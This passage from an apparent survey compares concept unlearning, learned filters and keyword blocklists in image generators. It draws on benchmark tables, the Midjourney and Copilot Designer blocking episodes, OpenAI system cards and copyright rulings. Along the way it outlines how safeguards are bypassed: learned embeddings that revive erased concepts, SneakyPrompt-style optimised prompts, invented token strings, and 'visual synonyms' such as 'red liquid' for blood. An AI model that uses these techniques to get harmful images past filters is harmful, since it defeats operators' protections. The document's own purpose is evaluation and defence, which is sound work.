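In SEE's published figures for six methods, the share of images still showing the erased concept and the share showing preserved ones have a correlation of −0.14, or practically none. A consistent trade-off between erasure and preservation would produce a strong positive correlation. UCE did better than both ESD and SPM at erasure and preservation. Six methods are too few to rule out a trade-off, but these six clearly don't all follow one.

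In EraseBench's test of lookalikes, the apparent strong trade-off between erasure and preservation depends on UCE alone, which erased the least and preserved the most. The other four methods left the target in 8% to 25% of images, yet they all preserved lookalikes in 64–66%. Replacing ESD with Receler in that test would have greatly improved erasure with almost no loss of lookalikes, but the same change would have greatly reduced preservation of similar artists.

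Better training can also improve both erasure and the preservation of unrelated content. When Komaei Koma and colleagues tested EraseAnything on Flux, the standard version lowered the CLIP score from 0.235 to 0.223. Weighting the training towards the troublesome starting noises improved erasure and recovered part of the lost score.

*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that removed German Shepherds completely, with a classifier recognising none. Average accuracy on five similar dog breeds was 77.8%, compared with 75.3% for an earlier method, FADE. The gain is small, but the result shows that one breed can be completely removed without also removing similar ones.

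These results suggest that there is a limit to how well any method can both erase the target and preserve other content, but that many current methods fall short of it. A developer using one of those methods may be able to improve both erasure and preservation by switching methods or changing the training. At the limit, further erasure damages other content, particularly concepts that share features with the target.

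The best method also depends on the task. MACE did well on single objects in EMMA but badly on three unsafe themes at once. Differences in settings between studies make such results harder to compare, so *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) runs 12 methods and nine measures in shared software. Its public leaderboard covers nudity and also shows significant trade-offs. *eval-unlearn* is the newest of these benchmarks, but it measures general quality on everyday captions, and users must supply the prompts for one of its two retention scores. EraseBench and EMMA therefore remain more useful for finding damage to concepts close to the removed one.

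### A refused request and a changed model

A learned filter can also block permitted content by mistake, but it does not change the generator. Each false alarm affects only one request. The user can see the refusal and reword the prompt, and the operator can review the case and adjust the threshold.

If unlearning damages a model's ability to draw panthers, the damage affects every later request for one, and the user gets no message explaining why the picture looks wrong. Participants in EraseBench's human study could see the damage by comparing the edited model's picture with the original model's, but an ordinary user sees only one picture and may assume that the generator is bad at drawing animals. An operator who kept the old weights can restore them, but people who downloaded the edited model will have the damaged version until they replace their own copies.

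The changes can also affect unrelated prompts that a developer would have little reason to check. Wei and colleagues compared images of "a person" with images of men and women. In the unmodified model, the neutral images were slightly closer to the images of men, by 0.005 on a similarity score. After ESD erased everyday objects, the gap averaged 0.014. That gap is still small, and the results table gives no margin of error. Wei and colleagues also say that ESD consistently increased ethnic bias, but their published CLIP scores don't support this, since the gap between Black and White people fell from 0.031 to 0.025.

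Safe Latent Diffusion falls between a filter and unlearning. It can alter a permitted picture without notifying the user, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the operator can switch it off for a single request.

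## Studies that test filters and unlearning side by side

The filtering and unlearning results covered so far come from separate tests with different prompts, models and detectors, so they can't show which approach blocks more. A few studies test both on the same prompts, but their rankings disagree, largely because they use different filters, attacks and judges.

### One learned filter and seven unlearning methods

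Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, built a learned filter that screens finished images, and compared it with seven unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The filter uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches a forbidden phrase, such as "R2D2", and an acceptable one, such as "robot". Its score is

$$\frac{e^{s_u/\tau}}{e^{s_u/\tau}+e^{s_a/\tau}}$$

where $s_u$ and $s_a$ are the image's similarities to the forbidden and acceptable phrases, and $\tau$ is 0.01. With such a small $\tau$, a lead of only 0.03 for the forbidden phrase gives a score of 95%. Stable Diffusion's own filter appears to check only the similarity to forbidden concepts. Adding the acceptable phrase let the researchers train their filter to push the two meanings apart, which makes it harder to fool.

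The study tested 11 concepts: nudity, violence, five characters and four celebrities. It used an unmodified copy of CLIP to check whether each final image matched the forbidden phrase better than the acceptable one. The table averages the published scores. Lower scores are better in every column except the last, which measures how well the system handles everyday captions. The two attack columns cover all 11 concepts.

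| Method | Nudity and violence | Characters | Celebrities | Attack with optimised prompts | Attack with a learned embedding | Everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| ESD | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| UCE | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| SDD | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Moderator | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
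| Espresso (filter) | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name like a blank prompt. Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia, which the table omits, erased less on average than any of these.

UCE, SDD and Moderator came close to the filter on celebrities, where the prompts included the celebrities' names. All seven unlearning methods scored above 0.5 on nudity and violence, where the prompts came from I2P and mostly didn't contain those words. The filter's lead is therefore largest on prompts that omit the keyword, as one would expect if keyword-anchored unlearning mainly affects the keyword.

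Moderator was the only unlearning method that withstood the learned embedding on most concepts, but it failed on nudity and violence even without an attack. It trains on 120 pictures of the concept and subtracts the resulting change from the weights, like the task vector method that Lu and colleagues found hard to reverse. It also did the most damage to the model's output on everyday captions.

### How far to trust the filter's lead

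The comparison favours the filter, Espresso, in one respect, because Espresso is a fine-tuned version of CLIP and CLIP also judged the results. If CLIP fails to recognise a nude figure, the image can pass both the filter and the judge. A judge unrelated to CLIP would have been fairer to the unlearned models.

Das and colleagues assume that an attacker can study a private copy of the model and filter but has to get images through the operator's system. This assumption matters most for the learned embedding, because people who can supply one usually have the weights and can leave out the filter. The column for optimised prompts is more relevant to hosted services, and in that column the filter's lead over UCE is 0.07 to 0.34 rather than 0.04 to 0.94.

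Espresso's low scores on everyday captions are puzzling because a filter doesn't change the images it lets through. It scored lower on average than six of the seven unlearning methods, with 0.59 for violence and 0.37 each for Nemo and Captain Marvel. In a separate test on the same kind of captions, the violence filter wrongly blocked only 8% of images, so its average should have stayed around 0.92 even if every blocked image scored zero. The metric may instead reflect changes to the filter's own copy of CLIP.

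The researchers blame ambiguous names, since Nemo is also the name of a ship's captain. Changing the forbidden phrase to "Nemo fish" raised the score to 0.97 on their validation captions, and the filter still caught the character. A learned filter can evidently also depend on the choice of keyword, but the researchers corrected this mistake by choosing a more precise phrase and retraining the filter, without changing the generator.

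Unsafe Diffusion, another learned filter, did much worse than Espresso. Trained on 776 images, it missed 39% of nude images, 90% of violent ones and all the hateful ones, while Espresso missed 14%, 20% and 42%. If the study had included only Unsafe Diffusion, unlearning would probably have looked better at suppressing violence. SneakyPrompt, an attack designed to get prompts past filters, raised Espresso's miss rate to 40% for nudity and from 53% to 70% for disturbing images.

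### A test in which unlearning beat the filter

In *PromptGuard*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking with the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their own defence is a "soft prompt", a learned embedding that matches no real word and that the system adds to every user's prompt. They trained it to steer unsafe requests towards edited, harmless versions of the same pictures. Attackers use similar learned embeddings with the opposite aim.

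The first four columns give the percentage of images that a classifier judged unsafe. The CLIP score is for harmless captions, so higher is better.

| Defence | Sexual | Violent | Political | Disturbing | CLIP score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 30.0 | 36.2 | 19.5 | 26.52 | 1.38 |
| UCE | 1.8 | 8.2 | 29.8 | 7.8 | 25.35 | 6.03 |
| SafeGen | 2.2 | 30.8 | 33.0 | 20.3 | 26.56 | 1.41 |
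| Built-in image filter | 15.7 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 16.2 | 26.46 | 1.39 |
| SLD, maximum | 36.3 | 9.7 | 37.3 | 8.3 | 24.31 | 7.06 |
| Prompt rewriting (POSI) | 45.2 | 18.5 | 34.7 | 13.2 | 25.00 | 6.15 |
| PromptGuard | 1.5 | 5.2 | 12.2 | 4.5 | 25.96 | 1.39 |

UCE left fewer unsafe images than the built-in filter in all four categories. The filter mainly detects sexual content, so it made little difference in the other categories. But it interfered less than UCE with harmless requests and hardly affected their CLIP score.

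SafeGen is an unlearning method that trains the self-attention layers on images, so it doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt. It removed nearly as much sexual content as UCE without lowering the CLIP score. But it had almost no effect on the other categories, even after Yuan and colleagues retrained it on their own data.

UCE's advantage over the filter also depends on how the images are judged. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model applied to the same categories, flagged sexual content in 11.3% of UCE's images, up from 1.8% with the earlier judge. The filter's figure rose only from 15.7% to 16.8%. Komaei Koma and colleagues had similarly found that people identified much more nudity in unlearned models' images than detectors did.

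On three sets of attack prompts, the model produced unsafe images 6.0% of the time with UCE and 60.5% of the time without protection, while the built-in filter let them through 21.4% of the time. The Espresso study found near-total recovery of content that UCE had removed, but its attack supplied an embedding directly, so the results don't conflict. UCE can be a reasonable defence against typed prompts and still fail against an attacker who has the weights.

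### The same methods in a second laboratory

*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reuses the PromptGuard benchmark, so the two papers should give similar results for the methods they both test. The table compares their results and gives time as a multiple of the unmodified model's.

| Method | Sexual images, Yuan et al. | Sexual images, Jing et al. | Time, Yuan et al. | Time, Jing et al. |
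|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 1.8% | 13.9% | 4.4× | 1.6× |
| SafeGen | 2.2% | 2.5% | 1.0× | 5.6× |
| SLD, strong | 41.8% | 56.2% | 4.9× | 3.9× |
| PromptGuard | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.0× | 1.0× |

The results for UCE differ more than sevenfold, even though they cover the same categories and use the same type of classifier. The timings aren't reliable either. UCE shouldn't slow generation at all, and Yuan and colleagues warn that their comparison isn't fully fair because UCE's code doesn't use Diffusers, the optimised software library that methods such as SafeGen rely on. SLD's extra time is easier to explain because SLD does additional work at every denoising step.

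PromptSafe also uses a soft prompt, but a learned classifier first rates how harmful the user's prompt is, and this rating sets the strength of the defence. It left 2.4% of images unsafe on average, compared with 6.2% for PromptGuard and 11.1% for UCE, and added no measurable time. In a test on sexual content, removing the classifier lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions from 26.3 to 22.6.

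The classifier reintroduces a known weakness of filters, which is that altered inputs can mislead them. When Jing and colleagues altered prompt embeddings in this way, the classifier's accuracy on harmful prompts fell from 99.1% to 69.6%, and the share of unsafe images rose from 6.3% to 11.0%.

Espresso, PromptGuard and PromptSafe each performed best in the paper that introduced it. PromptGuard has the best independent support, because a competing group also found that it beat UCE, SafeGen and SLD. But PromptGuard's soft prompt, like a filter, is separate from the model's weights, so people who run the model themselves can leave it out.

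### Copyrighted characters

He and colleagues tested only controls that leave the model unchanged, so their results show how much an operator can do without unlearning. On Playground, when users gave a character's name, combining prompt rewriting with negative prompts worked far better than using either alone, leaving about 4 of 50 characters recognisable.

The combination also worked on other models. It reduced the count from 33 to fewer than 2 on Stable Diffusion XL, from about 34 to 2 on DeepFloyd IF, and from 28 to 11 on VideoFusion, a video generator. On Playground, the score for how well the images matched the general request rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.81.

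A generic negative prompt, "Copyrighted character", had no effect, so the operator needs to identify the character. When the negative prompt included the character's name, descriptions that didn't name the character produced about 10 characters, down from 21.

The researchers tested whether software could spot such requests by asking a language model whether a description resembled any copyrighted character. The model caught 93.7% of 200 character descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of 200 ordinary prompts. These rates measure only how well it recognises a character request. Picking the right character for the negative prompt may be harder.

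A false alarm would probably matter less here than in a filter that refuses requests. If the system mistakenly adds "Mario" to the negative prompt for a mountain landscape, the user will probably still get a mountain landscape.

### Where a bare word list fits in

Few studies compare a keyword blocklist alone with unlearning. Most of the filters tested against unlearning are learned, and frameworks such as the one by Mansi and colleagues mainly compare unlearning techniques with one another.

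In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, one of the few studies to test both methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a benchmark of 6,432 risky prompts through filters and unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated two images per prompt and counted a failure if either showed the risky content. The unprotected model's failure rates match across the filter and unlearning experiments for cartoon characters and political figures, so these categories allow the safest comparison between the two methods.

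| Defence | Cartoon characters | Political figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 91.4% |
| Word list | 3.0% | 17.8% |
| Learned text filter | 58.8% | 30.7% |
| UCE | 54.5% | 23.9% |
| SPEED, another editing method | 85.4% | 20.1% |

The word list performed best by a wide margin, but the test conditions were ideal for it. Zhang and colleagues built the list from the test prompts and included every character's and politician's name that appeared in them. The instructions for writing the character prompts also required each prompt to include the character's name. But the learned text filter was not designed to detect copyrighted characters. Every prompt was risky, so the test can't measure how many harmless requests the list would block.

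The result for characters, based on prompts covering roughly 200 Disney and Pokémon characters, does point to an advantage of word lists. A list can take another 200 names without weakening the existing entries, whereas Pham and colleagues found that UCE damaged images of other celebrities far more when it erased ten people instead of one.

The blocklist was much weaker when attackers replaced risky words with invented strings that had a similar effect on the generator. The learned text filter handled those strings best, but it let through more prompts in which a language model had expressed the request through metaphor. This fits the Latent Guard experiments, in which synonyms defeated a blocklist far more often than a learned filter.

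Studies of unlearning can also show indirectly how a blocklist would perform, because a blocklist doesn't change the model, and any prompt without a listed word gives the same result as the unmodified model. In the EraseBench results for "cat", UCE still produced a recognisable cat in 47% of images and ESD in 14%, while a whole-word list containing only "cat" would stop every prompt with that word. But the list would miss other wordings such as "kitten", leaving kittens at 100%, compared with 73% for UCE and 29% for ESD. It would also spare neighbouring concepts such as lynxes, which would stay at the original 94%, whereas UCE reduced them to 69% and ESD to 75%.

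A developer can also use a list of words to steer generation. Chen and colleagues gave the same 14 keywords, including "nudity", "corpse" and "blood", to every method that accepts only text as its target. Methods that intervene during generation worked better overall than those that retrain the weights. If the operator controls the system, unlearning may therefore not be the most effective use of a keyword list.

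Broader or stronger unlearning doesn't reliably solve the problem of wording. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) argues that text-based erasure either misses indirect prompts or spoils the images produced by harmless ones, and proposes defining the target with images as well as text. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) finds that aggressive erasure often makes models worse at combining several elements in a picture, even when the prompt is unrelated to the erased concept.

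The table below compares the four approaches, using these studies and the earlier tests.

| Approach | Rewording | Access to the weights | Harmless requests | Running cost | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Misses any wording not on the list | Users can leave it out | Blocks innocent uses of listed words | Almost none | Edit the list |
| Learned filter | Handles many synonyms, but can miss unfamiliar harms and optimised prompts | Users can leave it out | Wrongly refuses some requests | Milliseconds to seconds per request | Adjust the threshold or concepts, or retrain the filter |
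| Keyword-anchored unlearning | Covers some other wordings, but is weaker without the name | Stays in the weights, but learned embeddings often revive the concept | Can damage related concepts without any notice | None per image after an edit lasting from under a minute to hours | Redo the edit and reissue the weights |
| Broad-target unlearning | Often better with varied prompts, but mixed results without the name | Stays in the weights and often resists recovery better, but not reliably | Ranges from less damage than with one keyword to much more | None per image, but often longer training | Revise the prompts or images, retrain and reissue the weights |

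## Blocklists and other safeguards in deployed services

Companies that run image generators rarely publish comparisons of their safeguards, so outsiders have to infer which ones they use from refused prompts, company documents and court cases. This evidence has no control group, and much of it comes through news reports. But it shows how companies respond once a problem is public, and in two well-documented cases they blocked words.

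### Banned words on Midjourney

In early 2023, Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, asked the image generator Midjourney for a fun picture of a placenta as a gift for a friend who studies the organ. Midjourney rejected the prompt. The Intercept (2023) recounts that Rockwell found other banned words and sent them to MIT Technology Review. The banned words she found included "fallopian tubes", "mammary glands", "uterine", "cervix" and "vulva", but not terms from general biology.

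PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), which summarised the magazine's findings, described the ban as a temporary measure against pornographic, shocking or gory pictures. Midjourney also temporarily locked out some users who typed a banned word. A false alarm could therefore lock someone in Rockwell's position out of the service, as well as blocking the prompt.

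A request for a labelled diagram of the cervix and a request for a gory picture of one use the same noun, so neither whole-word nor substring matching can separate them. A learned filter could take the rest of the sentence into account, though it might still refuse. The Intercept also showed that OpenAI's DALL·E rejected a prompt for "abortion pills", but a user can't tell from such a refusal whether a word list or a classifier caused it.

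Nover reported in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that Midjourney later began blocking images of President Joe Biden and former president Donald Trump. Names suit a blocklist better than anatomical terms because fewer innocent prompts contain them by accident, though "trump card" is an exception. But blocking a politician's name also blocks satire and ordinary news illustration.

### Microsoft's two-day fix

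On 6 March 2024, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones sent letters to US regulators and the company's board about Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image tool, which runs on OpenAI's technology. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, reported that Jones thought the tool made harmful pictures too easily. CNBC described some of these pictures, which showed demons and monsters alongside terms about abortion rights, teenagers with assault rifles, sexualised women in violent scenes, and underage drinking.

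Two days later, Microsoft was blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), according to a CNBC report relayed in The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Stuff (2024), a South African technology site, tried the prompts itself and got a message that something "may have triggered Microsoft's Responsible AI guidelines".

None of the three phrases names a violent image. "Pro choice" is a political position, but the generator illustrated it with monsters. Microsoft blocked this harmless phrase because of the images the model produced, whereas the keyword in the Mario examples named the thing the developer wanted to remove. As a result, people on either side of the abortion debate who wanted a poster were refused too. If the software matches "four twenty" wherever it occurs, it also blocks requests for a picture of a train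 leaving at four twenty.

The change did not remove the tool's underlying ability to draw violent scenes. The Decoder noted that it could still produce violent car crashes and that copyright problems remained. Before the change, the tool had drawn Disney-branded handguns, beer cans and vape pens, according to GZERO Media.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reported that Microsoft also blocked the misspelling "pro choce". Staff could have added that variant to a list, or the software could have used approximate matching or a learned filter. The tool also began refusing requests for pictures of children playing assassins with assault rifles. Because this is a whole scene rather than a fixed phrase, the refusals suggest that Microsoft changed more than a word list, but they don't prove it.

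The best argument for Microsoft's blocklist is speed. A company can block a phrase the same day a journalist asks about it and unblock it the next week. Even after a quick edit such as UCE's, a careful operator would have to test the model for damage before releasing it. Microsoft was also using a model from its partner OpenAI, so changing the weights would presumably have involved OpenAI.

### Ketchup for blood

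OpenAI had recognised the problem of rewording well before this. The essay *or, of assumptions, biases and filters* includes a passage that appears to come from the company's documentation for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. Filtering the training data seemed to have weakened the model's response to explicit requests, but users could still get similar results by describing the look of what they wanted. OpenAI called such descriptions "visual synonyms", such as ketchup for blood.

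The essay's author used the same trick for a harmless picture, replacing "Moby Dick whale" with "big blue whale", apparently because a filter had blocked the original wording.

DALL·E 3 had the same problem. Early versions could still produce nudity or sexual content, and a prompt could use "red liquid" in place of "blood". OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* acknowledges that such visual synonyms "point to a weakness of input classifiers", which are learned filters that screen prompts.

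A learned filter can often catch an ordinary synonym because it means the same thing as the blocked word. Visual synonyms are harder to catch because they describe something that only looks the same. "Red liquid", used in place of "blood", is a harmless phrase, so even a filter that interprets it correctly should let it through.

Keyword-anchored unlearning has the same difficulty. Erasing "blood" would affect "red liquid" only as far as the model's representations of the two overlap, and adding "red liquid" to the target might also impair the model's ability to depict wine and paint. The passage about DALL·E 2 proposed training prompt classifiers on the content that prompts produce, as well as on explicit language. A filter that examines the finished image addresses the problem more directly, though it may have to distinguish blood from similar-looking substances such as ketchup.

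For DALL·E 3, OpenAI used both prompt classifiers and ChatGPT, which writes users' image prompts and declines to write some of them. The company also mentions improvements to the model itself.

### OpenAI's safeguards in 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes checks at several stages. Classifiers remove some harmful material from the training data. When a request arrives, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. A separate "safety reasoning model", which can interpret text and images, checks everything that goes into the generator, including uploaded images. It also checks the generated image before the user sees it.

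The card mentions neither a word blocklist nor unlearning. This doesn't rule out either one, since the card gives little detail about how OpenAI trained the generator. Every check it describes for blocking a request or a finished picture is a learned filter, which OpenAI can update without changing the generator's weights.

OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The table gives some results for Sunburst, one of two models in the release.

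| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

An unsafe picture reached the user about once in 92 attempts. In most categories, blocking contributed little because the large majority of prompts produced a safe picture. For sexual prompts, however, blocking provided almost all of the protection.

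The overall failure rate also does not show differences between the filters. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture, the safeguards stopped 99.4% of unsafe sexual pictures but only 78% of those depicting wrongdoing. These are upper estimates, since some blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures.

Some categories contain few prompts. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would mean that Sunburst let through one unsafe picture and the previous version, Images 2.0, let through four. OpenAI says that none of the differences between versions in the unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant. The figures for extremism are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, and a version with no failures in 39 attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

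The card gives no result for harmless prompts, so OpenAI's figures do not provide a false alarm rate like those Cheng and colleagues measured for earlier systems. Even a low rate matters at this scale. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which announced the next version that November, puts usage at 4 billion images a week. If the filters wrongly blocked one permitted image in a thousand, they would block about 4 million permitted images a week.

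XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares how Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 respond to risky prompts. Nano Banana Pro was safe 52% of the time and tended to turn the request into something milder. Seedream was safe 40% of the time, and it either blocked a request or produced a highly toxic or disturbing picture. Seedream's failures are direct evidence of residual capability, because its generator could still draw the content once a request got past the filters. The researchers attribute Nano Banana Pro's milder pictures to changes in the prompt, so its result doesn't show that its generator lacks that ability.

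*OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, October 2026) reported that security researchers could still bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's and Google's recent image models.

### Prompt blocking in court

On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held the company behind a Chinese image generation service liable for copyright infringement and found that it had failed to take reasonable care, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. The service produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, when users typed prompts containing the keyword "Ultraman", as Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) explain in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*.

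According to a summary of the ruling by the NYS Science & Technology Law Center at Syracuse University, the court awarded damages and ordered the company to filter the service's output, but declined to order the removal of Ultraman images from the company's data. The centre points out that it is hard to say how much filtering a court can demand.

A blocklist containing "Ultraman" would stop prompts like those in the case, but it might not stop prompts that describe the character without naming him, as with Mario. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, recommends that other providers filter keywords and remove infringing material from the training database. The second measure goes further than the Guangzhou order.

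In a later case, a platform's users made and shared their own models of Ultraman. The Hangzhou Internet Court found the platform liable for contributing to infringement because it had not taken the necessary preventive measures, and a higher court upheld the verdict, according to Hogan Lovells. Unlearning or filtered training data in the platform's base model would not be enough, because users could teach the model Ultraman through further training, as Creţu and colleagues did with Sprigatito. The platform also has to control which models people upload.

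Getty Images, a large photo agency, sued Stability AI in Britain over Stable Diffusion, alleging among other things that some of the model's pictures copied its photographs. The High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) records that Stability AI had blocked the prompts said to have produced those examples. Getty accepted that this had "substantially achieved" the relief it could have won, and it dropped the claim about outputs before judgment.

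Getty's case against Stability AI doesn't establish that blocking prompts is a legal defence. Getty also wrote in June 2025 that its decision to abandon claims reflected "the impact of oral evidence". When Mrs Justice Joanna Smith dismissed the abandoned claims that December, she wanted the order to make clear that the court had never ruled on them (High Court, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025).

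The case also provides little evidence of how well the blocking worked. The block applied to the prompts alleged to have produced the examples in evidence, and the judgment's account of why the claim ended doesn't cover other wordings. Stability AI could enforce the block only on systems it controlled. By December the company had retired all the models in question, but retiring an open-weight model doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

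A prompt blocklist is poorly suited to stopping the imitation watermarks at issue in Getty's trade mark claim, which partly succeeded. Getty alleged that normal use of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with its marks on them. The judge found that most users who saw such a mark would throw the picture away, so they presumably hadn't asked for it. The prompt therefore may not contain any word to block, and an operator would have to catch the watermark in the finished picture or change what the model draws.

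### What outsiders can't learn

A picture of Mario from a hosted service shows that its generator can draw him, but a refusal leaves the question open because it could come from a word list, a learned filter or a language model that didn't pass the request on. If the service returns a generic plumber instead, the operator may have used unlearning to remove Mario from the model or may only have rewritten the prompt.

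Error messages sometimes show where a request was blocked. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that OpenAI's API refused requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT. The error message listed the category of the violation as "sexual" and the stage of the block as "output", which means that the generator made a picture and the filter then withheld it. Either the model still draws sexual content or the filter was wrong, and the developer can't tell which without seeing the picture.

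The complaint also suggests that a company can apply different safeguards to different customers, so the results of testing its website may not apply to its programming interface. Test results can also go out of date quickly, because an operator can change its filters at any time. For example, testing the prompt "pro choice" in Copilot Designer on 5 March 2024 and again on 8 March would have given opposite results.

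When a company keeps its model's weights private, outsiders can't use the most revealing recovery attacks, which involve supplying a learned embedding, training the model further or comparing its weights with an earlier version. They therefore have no good way to check the company's claim to have removed a concept. Keeping the weights private also gives the service some protection against these attacks, but if someone stole the weights, that protection and every filter would be gone. Users and regulators can't tell how much of the removed content the model could then produce.

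Error rates are the easiest of these gaps for a company to fill. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card includes evaluations on test data and in use, results by demographic group and a list of known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a rare step in a field where platforms have relied on very few classifiers, all of them opaque. They argue that such figures help other platforms use the classifier effectively and improve on it. An operator could publish the same kind of evaluation for the filters around its image generator, including how many harmless requests they block, without releasing the generator's weights.
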